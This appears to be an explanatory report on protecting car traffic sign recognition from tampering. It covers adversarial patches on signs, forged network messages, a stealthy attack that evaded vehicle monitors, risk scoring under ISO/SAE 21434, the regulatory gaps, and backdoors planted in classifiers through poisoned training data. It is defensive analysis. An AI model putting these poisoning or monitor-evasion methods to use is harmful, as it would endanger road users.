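# Protecting traffic sign recognition in cars from tampering during testing and use

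## How a car reads road signs and where it can be tampered with

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that finds road signs in camera images, identifies them and reports the result to the driver or to other parts of the car. As Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*, the camera typically sits behind the windscreen near the inside mirror, and the result appears on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which takes the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and warns drivers who exceed it or holds the car back.

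Reading a sign takes several steps, and the hardware, software and data come from different companies. For example, a car approaches a village at 50 km/h, and a round sign with a red border and the number 30 stands by the first houses. The car should read the sign, show 30 to the driver and pass that limit to its speed assistance.

### From the sign to the speed limit

What an attacker can do depends on their access. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes physical access to the car's exposed sensors or objects near the car, remote access to the data and signals the car receives, and privileged access to its stored software, data and settings.

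Light from the sign passes through the lens onto an image sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers. At 200 metres a sign may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by Lazar, Sridhar and other engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm. At 50 metres, some 11 seconds later in this example, the same sign covers roughly 40 by 40.

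Tampering at this point requires only physical access to the roadside. Someone can put tape or a printed pattern on the sign, or cover the lens of a parked car. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says in *Automated driving as an AI application area* that an attacker can also project a sign onto a wall or show it on an electronic billboard, and the camera will record it much like a metal one. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. An attacker can also make the system read one speed limit as another.

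A processor beside the camera's sensor corrects brightness and colour, and a cable carries the images to a control unit, a computer that runs one or more vehicle functions. A device spliced into that cable could replace live images with recorded ones, but installing it requires dismantling part of the car. Altering the camera's software would have a similar effect but would require privileged access.

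A detector on the control unit searches each image and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, and a classifier then names the sign. Some designs use a separate neural network for each step. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) starts from YOLOv2, a network that saves time by locating and naming objects in a single pass. In both designs, the results depend on a model file of learned numbers. Anyone who can write to the control unit's storage can change that file, and anyone who could influence the training data may have altered its contents before the car was built.

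A single image is weak evidence, so the system tracks the sign from frame to frame and combines the readings. The roadworks system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) accepts a limit only after it has tracked the sign for at least 15 frames with at least 80% consistency. At 30 frames a second, that is half a second in which at least 12 of 15 readings agree. A sticker that fools the system from only one angle will probably fail this check, but an attacker with privileged access could lower the thresholds. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes a spatial memory, also used in many commercial cars, that keeps a detected sign until the car has passed its position.

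After tracking a sign, the car must still determine whether the sign applies to it. A 30 sign on an exit lane, for example, may be legible but irrelevant to a car that stays on the main road. Lazar and colleagues therefore add another classifier, which estimates whether the sign is blocked, whether it is readable and whether it belongs to the car's own road.

The car then compares the reading with its map. If they differ, the outcome depends on a choice the carmaker made in advance, as Hana Stolařová, who leads development of the function at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz in *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě*. Most maps do not update online, so the map may be wrong. An attacker could also interfere remotely, either by falsifying the map data on its way to the car or by disturbing the satellite positioning so that the car looks up the wrong road.

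This late step can produce an error even when the sign was read correctly and no attacker is involved. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla with the company's supervised self-driving system for about 400 km. According to the Reuters account in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, but the system often gave the limit as 50. Tesla did not respond to Reuters, and the cause has not been established. But if the screen showed the right sign, the error probably arose after the classifier had identified it.

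Finally, the control unit sends the speed limit over the vehicle network to the display and the speed assistance system. A false message on that network could overwrite a correct reading. An attacker could send one by plugging in a device or by breaking in remotely. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report for two EU bodies, describes a scenario in which an intruder breaks into the car's head unit over the internet and moves from there into the internal network.

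### What the neural network learns

A neural network learns to read signs from labelled images, without anyone writing a rule such as "a red ring around a 3 and a 0 means 30". The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it an image, compares its output with the image's correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over a large collection of images. In the networks that dominate image recognition, early layers come to respond to edges and dark areas, and deeper layers to more complex patterns.

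The last layer gives a score to each sign on a fixed list, and the sign with the highest score is chosen. A common formula turns these raw scores into percentages by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, if the raw scores are 6 for "30", 2 for "50" and 1 for "80", then "30" gets about 98%. If a few strips of tape raise the score for "80" from 1 to 10, the result changes to "80", also with about 98%.

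That percentage measures how far one label is ahead of the others on the list, not whether the image resembles anything in the training data. Unless the designers add a category for "none of these", the network cannot give that answer. It has also learned whatever patterns separated the training images, which may not be the patterns people use. Dede and colleagues show how much the two can differ. A network correctly classified a photograph of a school bus with a score of 1.00. After a carefully calculated change to the pixels, of a kind people often cannot see, it labelled the picture guacamole with a score of 0.98.

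Visible changes can work too. In another reported case, black tape lengthened the middle line of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read 85 mph. A person would probably notice the tape and still read 35.

### How much harm a wrong limit does

*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) is the legal basis for speed assistance in the European Union, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. Every system must display the speed limit, and the manufacturer must add either a warning or a speed control.

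Most forms of the warning start with a flashing signal within 1.5 seconds of the driver exceeding the limit. If the driver does not slow down, a sound follows, or the accelerator pedal pushes or vibrates against the foot. In the 30 km/h zone, a driver at a steady 39 km/h gets this second warning after 3 seconds, and a driver just above 30 km/h gets it after 6. The sound must stop within 5 seconds to limit annoyance.

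The speed control reduces engine power and, in passenger cars and vans, may also brake. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the manufacturer must not require the driver to floor the pedal to do so. The driver can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

If tampering makes the car read the village's 30 km/h limit as 80, the effect depends on how the car uses the limit. If the car only displays it, the driver sees the wrong icon and may well ignore it. A speeding warning would stay silent at 50 km/h, and a speed control would do nothing either, because it can only cap the speed, not raise it. In these cases the driver loses a safeguard but is otherwise no worse off than in an older car. According to Auto.cz, a wrong limit also affects adaptive cruise control, and a version that adopts new limits by itself could accelerate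 towards 80 km/h in the village.

Reading a speed limit as lower than it is can also be dangerous in a car with speed control. If the car reads a limit of 30 km/h while travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, it may slow down at up to 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, it would reach 30 km/h in a little over 8 seconds. The driver can override this, but has to react before the traffic behind gets too close.

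As cars automate more of the driving, it matters less what the driver notices on the display and more how quickly the driver steps in. Claims Journal reports that the Tesla in the Belgian tests exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches and averaged 44 km/h there. The Flemish transport ministry holds that the driver remains fully responsible.

The override may not last. 24 Chasa's *ЕС въвежда система, която автоматично спира колите при превишена скорост*, which relays a report in The Telegraph, describes early talks between the Commission and carmakers about systems that drivers could suspend only briefly, in emergencies. The Commission says it has no final proposal. Such a rule would make a forged 30 sign considerably more useful to an attacker.

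### Attack, fault or poor performance

When the display wrongly shows 50 in the village, no one can tell why from the display alone. Engineers divide protection into three kinds, according to the cause of the error.

Security deals with errors that someone deliberately causes. For example, a teenager might stick a printed pattern on a 30 speed limit sign, causing the classifier to read it as 50. Vehicle cybersecurity law, mainly UN Regulation No. 155, covers such tampering.

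Functional safety is protection against harm from faults in electronics or software. For example, a corroded connector might stop images from reaching the control unit, which then keeps displaying the speed limit of 50 from the previous road. The European Commission requires a constant warning light whenever a failure stops the system from meeting its performance requirements. For faults that the electronics can detect, the light must come on without delay.

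Safety of the intended functionality covers cases in which the system performs too poorly for the situation, even though nothing is broken and nobody has interfered. For example, low sun shining into the lens can make the car miss a sign. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the British testing organisation Thatcham Research found an MG ZS displaying the wrong limit one time in four. The EU rule tolerates many such errors. A system passes the road test if it has the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

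The boundaries are less clear in practice. Mud on the lens produces the same image as paint. Dede and colleagues argue that the same technical weaknesses underlie deliberate and accidental failures of machine learning, so work on one often helps with the other. But a failure rate measured on ordinary roads does little to predict how often the system will fail when an attacker looks for a sticker that fools it.

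### From the first photograph to the last update

The car driving on the village road is at a late stage in a long process, and how the effects of tampering spread depends on when in that process it happens.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could change | Who feels the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Test cars record roads; people or software label the signs | Images and labels | Every car with the resulting model |
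| Training | Engineers fit the network to the labelled images | Training code, settings, borrowed models | Every car with the resulting model |
| Testing | Engineers measure errors in the laboratory and on roads | Test images, measurements, reports | Every car that ships with a hidden fault |
| Approval | An authority checks the vehicle type | Documents, or the software in the test car | Every car of that type |
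| Use | The car reads signs in traffic | Signs, lens, cable, network messages, stored software | Cars that pass one sign, or a single car; many cars if the attack works remotely |
| Update | The manufacturer sends new software and maps | The update files or the server | Every car that installs the update |

The early stages are hard to inspect because the datasets are large and many parties take part. The Qualcomm collection that Lazar and colleagues use holds 142 million labelled objects from more than 60 countries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate against machine-learning systems, distinguishes the owner of the data, its provider, the providers of code and model designs, the company that trains the model, the company that owns it and the company that runs it for customers. In a car project, these could easily be half a dozen firms.

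Type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before it may be sold, does not show that a car can read altered signs. The European Commission specifies that the speed assistance tests use signs with nothing covering them and no significant damage, including vandalism, which is reasonable for a performance test. Manufacturers must also describe, in confidence, how they protect the system against simple unauthorised modification, and they must keep speed limit detection reliable for 14 years after the car's manufacture. If the system uses a map, they must offer new map data at least once a year, and each delivery is another opportunity to tamper.

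### Who might tamper

A vandal can tamper with a road sign using a sticker or a spray can, without knowing anything about cars. Most of the damage stays local, and a road crew can undo it once someone notices.

An attacker may want to steal the model itself, which took years of data and engineering to build. The attacker can buy a car or a spare control unit and try to read out the model file. The theft itself doesn't make a car misread signs, but the copy allows a later white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the model's internal workings. This is usually easier than a black-box attack, which is made without that knowledge.

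Insiders already have privileged access, so an engineer or a labelling clerk can alter data, code or test results during ordinary work, and the change may look like a mistake. Suppliers can make similar changes from outside the company, and so can an intruder in an honest supplier's network. BSI considers manipulated training data more likely when data or ready-made models come from external sources.

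Remote intruders look for a flaw they can use over the internet. This generally takes more skill than putting a sticker on a sign, but one flaw may give them access to thousands of identical cars.

People tend to forget that a car's owner can also be an attacker. Some drivers dislike the beeping and have to switch it off at every start, so they may be tempted to disable it permanently. Owners have unlimited time with the car, can connect whatever they like to it, and may see nothing wrong in doing so. They mainly endanger themselves and the people near their car.

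These people can also work together. In an example from BSI, someone adds mislabelled training images of signs that carry a yellow sticky note. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly and passes its tests, but misreads a real sign when it has a sticky note on it. The person who puts the note there needs no access to the car. Hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off is called a backdoor, and one way to plant it is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data.

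## Deciding which attacks to guard against

A carmaker cannot guard equally well against vandals, owners, insiders and remote intruders, so its engineers have to set priorities. They do this in a threat analysis and risk assessment, where they list possible attacks, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide how to respond.

The usual method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces, and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. It is voluntary, but the law requires a risk assessment before a new car may be sold in the European Union.

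### From an asset to a risk value

Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, describe how an assessment begins. Engineers define the item, which is the vehicle function under study and the components that carry it out. For the car approaching the village, the item includes the camera, the control unit and the link to the speed assistance. They then take these steps:

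1. List the assets, which are components, data or messages worth protecting, and the property to protect in each: confidentiality, integrity or availability. The speed-limit message needs integrity, because the number has to arrive unchanged.
2. Describe the damage to road users. For example, the car takes the limit to be 80 km/h and passes the first houses much too fast.
3. Describe the threat that could cause this damage, such as a false speed limit on the vehicle network.
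4. Trace the attack paths, meaning the actions an attacker would take in order. One path starts with a device in the diagnostic socket, another with a break-in over the internet.
5. Rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Engineers do this separately for safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy.
6. Rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
7. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
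8. Choose a treatment: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party or retain it.

Engineers can search for attack paths by starting from a threat and working out how someone might carry it out, or by starting from a known weakness and working out what an attacker could do with it. Many also use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

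For step 7, the standard includes an example matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard's worked example is a headlamp system. In one scenario, an attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and uses it to send a false command to turn the headlamps off, and the car hits a tree in the dark. The impact is severe and the feasibility is medium, so the risk value is 4. In another scenario, the attacker floods the network with messages and the headlamps stay on low beam. The impact is moderate and the feasibility is low, so the risk value is 2.

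Feasibility is the hardest part to rate, and the standard does not prescribe a method. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists the three approaches that the standard offers as examples. The most detailed adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity an attack requires. Another borrows from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. The simplest depends only on whether the attacker works across a network, from nearby, on the device itself or through physical contact.

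In the points approach, a higher total means a harder attack. An attack that takes up to a week gets 1 point for time, and one that takes up to a month gets 4. Requiring a proficient attacker adds 3 points, and requiring an expert adds 6. Public knowledge adds no points, but an attack that needs confidential design data gets 7. Easy access adds 1 point and moderate access adds 4, while a laptop with ordinary accessories adds none. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

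### Four threats to the village sign

The ratings below are illustrative, since a real assessment would depend on the particular car, its suppliers and its existing protection. In all four cases, the car takes the village's 30 km/h limit to be 80 km/h.

| Threat | Points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment | Feasibility | Risk if the car only displays the limit | Risk if the limit controls the car's speed |
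|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the sign | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 | High | 3 | 5 |
| False speed-limit message on the vehicle network | 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8 | High | 3 | 5 |
| Poisoned training images | 4 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 18 | Medium | 2 | 4 |
| Replaced model file | 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21 | Low | 2 | 3 |

A proficient person with a printer, a week and easy access to the roadside could make and place the patch. The points reflect only this effort. Tests are needed to measure how often such a patch fools a real car, and a low success rate would justify a lower rating.

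For the false message, the attacker plugs a device into the car and uses publicly available information about its network. The rating assumes that the network does not check who sent a message. Breaking in over the internet might take an expert a month and require confidential knowledge, for a total of 21 points and low feasibility. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility rating, which here is the rating for the plug-in device. If the carmaker blocks that path, the feasibility falls to low and the risk falls from 5 to 3.

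A clerk at a labelling company who knows the confidential labelling rules could attack the training images while working on them for a month. Replacing the model file takes an expert who knows the control unit and has time alone with the car. A forgotten debug port, which developers use to look inside the computer, could shorten that job to a week. That would lower the attack's total score from 21 to 18 and raise its feasibility to medium.

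The two risk columns differ only in the assumed impact, which is moderate for a car that only displays the limit and severe for a cruise control that adopts new limits by itself. An assessor who expects drivers to trust the display could defend a higher rating for the display-only car.

If a speed control can slow a car down but not speed it up, a false speed limit reading of 30 on a motorway is more dangerous than a false reading of 80 in a village, so engineers have to assess readings that are too low separately from those that are too high.

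The ranking also leaves out the number of cars an attack can affect. A patch affects the cars that pass one sign, while poisoned images can affect every car that uses the resulting model, yet the patch gets the higher value. A manufacturer that relies on the ranking alone could spend its money defending against patches and neglect the risk from its data suppliers.

### How much the result depends on the method

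The simplest approach is based only on the attacker's position and would probably class the patch as a physical attack. Physical attacks get the lowest feasibility rating because the attacker has to be there in person. If the impact is severe, the patch would then have a risk value of 2 instead of 5, even though the car and the patch are the same. This approach is a poor fit for road signs because anyone can walk up to one.

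Marques and colleagues found a smaller difference. They rated the two headlamp attacks using a public catalogue of attack patterns, with points for how likely an attack is and how much skill it requires. The false "off" command got a 3 instead of the standard's 4, and the flooding attack got a 2, the same as under the standard. They suggest the lower value may be more realistic. But their published scale gives more points for a higher skill requirement, so a harder attack can be rated as more feasible, which makes the 3 hard to interpret.

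Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The new edition is to include more guidance on risk assessment, for example from a supplier's point of view, and at least two worked examples, so that no single one looks like a blueprint. A companion document, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), reached the draft stage in July 2026 and covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility.

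### Choosing a treatment

Avoiding a risk means removing its source. The carmaker could drop the feature that automatically accelerates to a new limit, or require the driver to confirm each increase. A patch could still put a wrong number on the display, but it could no longer speed the car up.

Most technical protections reduce a risk. The control unit can check the sender of a message to guard against false ones. It can also check the model file's digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the file comes from a known sender and has not changed. To guard against poisoned images, the carmaker can independently check samples of the labels.

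The carmaker can share a risk with a supplier, for instance through a contract that makes the labelling company responsible for screening its staff and keeping records. This makes the clerk's attack harder only if the company actually does the screening and keeps the records.

If a system only displays the sign reading, a carmaker might retain the risk of a patch attack because it expects drivers to notice a wrong number. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that when engineers share a risk, or retain it on the basis of an assumption, they must record the reason as a cybersecurity claim. The carmaker can then monitor whether the claim holds. If a later update connects the same reading to the cruise control, the claim that drivers will notice errors no longer justifies retaining the risk.

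### Rating attacks on neural networks

ISO/SAE 21434 was not written with neural networks in mind, and engineers have only begun to fill the gap. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combined the security assessment with the hazard analysis from functional safety, and applied both to a camera-based perception system whose tasks include recognising traffic signs.

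They combined the two because accidents and attacks can share a cause. For example, an object that was missing from the training data may appear in front of the car by chance, or someone may put it there on purpose. Separate teams could miss the connection, or each could assume the other is dealing with it.

Pavlitska and colleagues used three levels instead of the standard's four. They rated poisoned training images, a crafted object placed in the scene and a sticker on a vehicle that makes the road appear empty to the network as high risk overall. They rated poisoning as highly feasible because uploading manipulated images is easy, but the object and the sticker as only moderately feasible because the attacker has to get close.

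This reverses the order in the illustrative table above, mainly because the assumptions about the data differ. Uploading images is easy if a company trains on a public collection that anyone can add to, but much harder if the carmaker records roads with its own test cars and controls who labels the images. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and apply to cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. Some of the impact ratings would be lower with a driver watching the road.

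*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) examines the points for inside knowledge. The study tested whether an attacker could use only recordings of ordinary network traffic, rather than the manufacturer's design data, to deceive a car without setting off its alarms.

In a simulated lane-keeping system, the attacker can alter one signal, the car's reported position in the lane. The attacker learns from recordings to predict the signal's next normal value, then sends that prediction with a small error that gradually builds up. The steering corrects for a deviation that does not exist. The car moved 1.25 metres off its intended path, more than the lane's half-width of 0.9 metres. The seven monitors were set to a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, and none raised an alarm in more than 2.4% of the samples taken during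 the attack.

An attacker with full design data did no better than one with only recordings. Under the standard's point system, however, the attacker with design data needs 21 points, which rates as low feasibility, while the one with only recordings needs 8, which rates as high. If the impact is severe, the risk values are 3 and 5 respectively. Engineers who considered only the well-informed attacker would have underestimated the risk.

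The same paper found that the standard's risk value ignores detection. Sending random values also scored 5, even though the best monitor caught almost all of them. The standard offers a formula as an alternative to the matrix, in which the risk is 1 + I × F, where I stands for impact and F for feasibility. ud din and Ahmed multiply the product by E, the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses:

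Risk = 1 + I × F × E

For a severe and highly feasible attack, I × F is 4. The hidden attack has an E of about 0.98 and keeps a risk of 4.91, while the risk for the random values falls to 1.01. The adjustment is useful for comparing attacks, but it assumes that an alarm prevents harm. The car will still leave its lane if it only logs the alarm.

The experiment used a simulated 380 kg vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, with the attacker already positioned between the sensor and the control unit. A lane position changes smoothly, so a small error can go unnoticed, whereas a speed limit normally changes in one step, such as from 50 to 30. A single message with the number 80 therefore looks ordinary, and a monitor would have to compare it with the map or the camera's own reading to detect a false value. The most useful lesson for sign recognition is that the secrecy of design data is a weak reason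 to rate an attack's feasibility as low.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The legal duty comes from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) maintains. The regulation has applied in the EU to new types of mass-produced cars since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency updated in May 2026. The agency adds that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

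The manufacturer first needs a certified cybersecurity management system, meaning organised processes and responsibilities for handling cyber risks. These must cover development, production and the years after production ends, and must include monitoring cars in use. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. It must cover the vehicle's individual parts, how they interact with each other and with external systems, and risks from suppliers. The manufacturer must then put proportionate protection in place and, before approval, test that it works.

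The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the protective measures on a vehicle. The sample must focus on risks that the assessment rated as high but may include others. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete, the protection is missing or the manufacturer did not test enough.

The Italian transport ministry's procedure, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), allows up to three days for reviewing a vehicle type's documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. Assessors score each item 0, 1 or 2. The vehicle type passes if its average is at least 1.7, it has no zeros and the repeated tests succeed. The two days of repeated tests have to cover the whole car, from keyless entry to brakes, so the authority may well never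 test sign recognition.

### Where sign recognition appears in the regulation

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, along with measures against them. These entries come closest to sign recognition:

| Threat in Annex 5 | Example for sign recognition | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1: malicious messages inside the vehicle | A false limit reaches the speed assistance | Consider ways to detect malicious messages or activity |
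| 16.3: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Someone dazzles the camera with a light | Apply security controls to systems that have remote access |
| 28.2: leftovers from development, such as debug ports and developer passwords | An intruder replaces the model file through an open debug port | Follow good development practice and test security with adequate coverage |
| 32.1: added or replaced hardware, or manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Someone swaps the camera or puts a device in its cable | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

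The measures are general, and some do not fit the threat. For example, controls on remote access will not stop someone from shining a light into the camera lens. In such cases, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another suitable measure. Annex 5 also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. For a speed limit, this could mean checking the camera's reading against the map.

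Annex 5 does not mention training data. The closest entry, 27.1, covers hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, which could include a poisoned model from a supplier. The manufacturer's general duty to manage supplier risks supports this reading.

### Whether an altered sign counts

It is less clear whether the regulation covers a patch on a road sign. It defines cyber security as a condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which could exclude the patch. But it also requires manufacturers to consider the risks from all the threats in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk", which could include it.

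On the narrow reading, the regulation does not cover altered signs. A sign is painted metal that belongs to the road authority, and the patch does not change any of the car's electronic components. Annex 5 does not mention road signs. The words "any other relevant risk" cannot extend the regulation beyond its definition of cyber security, so a misread sign would fall under road maintenance and the safety of the intended functionality.

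On the broad reading, the car's function needs protection, and the patch attacks it through the camera. The regulation defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. A network that reads a sign as 80 because of a few strips of tape has such a weakness. Entry 32.1 also gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Like the patch, the magnet does not alter the car's software. It gives a working sensor false information.

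The broad reading is more convincing for the risk assessment. The regulation calls for an exhaustive assessment, and the magnet is hard to distinguish in principle from a printed pattern. The main difference is that only the magnet is attached to the vehicle. A manufacturer that includes altered signs also avoids a dispute with an authority that expects them to be covered.

Even then, the practical effect may be small. The manufacturer only has to provide proportionate protection, and the authority focuses its tests on highly rated risks. If the manufacturer uses the method that rates the patch a 2, the authority has little reason to test the car with a patched sign. The next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is unlikely to settle the matter, since Krzeszewski reports that its scope will stay the same and not include external systems.

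### How the EU AI Act reaches cars

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some on robustness and attacks by third parties. These would suit sign recognition well, but they do not apply to cars directly. EU vehicle laws are listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by that section from most of the Act (see the version with the latest changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Pavlitska and colleagues describe the Act as mandating robustness in automated driving, which is true only indirectly.

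The *EU AI Act* can also affect traffic sign recognition indirectly, through vehicle law. Article 109 adds a paragraph to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the legal basis for speed assistance. The paragraph requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. It belongs to an article on automated vehicles, so it matters more for self-driving functions than for ordinary speed assistance. Article 107 of the Act adds a similar duty to the general law on vehicle approval, which could apply more broadly.

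The 2026 amendment left this arrangement in place. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, it took effect on 27 July. It postpones the high-risk rules for AI in products to August 2028, but that deadline does not apply directly to carmakers.

The amendment also changes what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and that systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. A sign display sold only as a convenience might therefore fall outside the definition, but a system that changes the car's speed would be much harder to exclude.

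Another new provision, Article 60a, lets EU countries allow companies to test high-risk AI in vehicles under real-world conditions. Companies must first agree a test plan with the authority.

### China and the United States

China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to existing types in 2028. Like UN Regulation 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it also specifies technical requirements and test methods, so manufacturers have less freedom to decide what to test.

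The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the road-safety agency's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency can still order a recall if a weakness amounts to a safety defect. A 2025 Commerce Department rule bans certain connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, but it does not require tests of whether a car can read an altered sign.

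## Protecting the training data and labels

To guard against data poisoning, a carmaker has to know where its images came from, who could have changed them and what a change would do to the finished model.

### The path of one image

A test car photographs the 30 km/h sign at the edge of the village. Many people can alter the picture or its label before a network learns from it:

| Step | What happens | Who can alter the picture or its label |
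|---|---|---|
| Recording | A test car or a supplier's car saves the picture | The crew, the supplier, or a passer-by who sticks something on the sign beforehand |
| Upload | Staff copy the car's drive or send the file over a network | Workshop and network staff, or an intruder |
| Storage | A data centre keeps the file, often for years | Administrators, the cloud provider, or anyone with a stolen password |
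| Labelling | A clerk or a program draws a box around the sign and enters "30" | The clerk, the supervisor, or the maker of the labelling program |
| Selection | Engineers choose pictures for the next model | The engineers, who can also drop or duplicate pictures |
| Training | A program feeds the pictures to the network | The engineers, the cloud provider, or the authors of the training code |

A clerk can usually change the labels but not the pixels, while a storage administrator may be able to change both. A passer-by can change what the camera sees but not the label.

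### Three kinds of poisoning

The simplest kind of tampering is a wrong label, such as when a clerk enters "80" for pictures of speed limit 30 signs. If this happens often enough, the model confuses the two signs on ordinary roads, and a test with correctly labelled pictures will reveal the errors. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe an earlier experiment in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misread one class 99% of the time. They expected any test of this kind to expose the attack.

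A backdoor, like the one in BSI's yellow note example, is harder to notice because the model misreads only signs that carry the trigger. In some versions, the attacker leaves every label correct and adds the trigger to pictures of the sign that the attacker wants the model to report by mistake later.

The third kind consists of small changes to the pixels, called perturbations, that stop the network from learning useful features. For example, an attacker could add the same faint pattern to every picture of a 30 sign. The network relies on the pattern because it is easier to learn than the shape of the digits. Signs on the road don't have the pattern, so the network misreads them.

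### Why a backdoored model passes its test

An ordinary accuracy test uses pictures without the trigger, so it never activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with American road signs. Their normal model classified 90.0% of clean images correctly, and a model with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square classified 89.3% correctly. When a stop sign carried the square, the backdoored model classified it as a speed limit sign 90.3% of the time.

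However, the average did not show how much accuracy fell on speed-limit signs. The backdoored model classified 82.9% of them correctly, compared with 88.3% for the normal model. A model backdoored with a picture of a bomb as the trigger scored 76.3%. An engineer who compared the models' accuracy for each type of sign would have had a reason to investigate.

Newer attacks can leave fewer traces. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an image generator, a program that companies can use to create extra training pictures. When a user requests pictures of one sign, the generator sometimes draws a different sign with a small magenta square on it. The user files these pictures under the requested sign, so they are mislabeled without any clerical error. A classifier trained on them learns to classify any sign with the square as the requested sign.

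The researchers tested this on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of 43 kinds of sign, and on their own collection of 40 Canadian and US signs:

| Signs and training data | Clean images read correctly | Images with the square read as the attacker's sign |
|---|---|---|
| German, clean data | 98.2% | 3.9% |
| German, poisoned data | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| North American, clean data | 98.2% | 2.5% |
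| North American, poisoned data | 97.5% | 86.9% |

Accuracy on clean German signs fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Two models trained on clean data differed by almost as much, so few engineers would find the drop suspicious. The attack also needed few pictures. The generator drew the square in about 6% of the pictures of the requested German sign, or roughly 60 of the 43,000 training pictures.

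The researchers also tried to make the classifier misread only one chosen sign, but the square affected other signs too. A defender could therefore discover such a backdoor by testing the trigger on any of several signs.

### The 2025 study of faint perturbations

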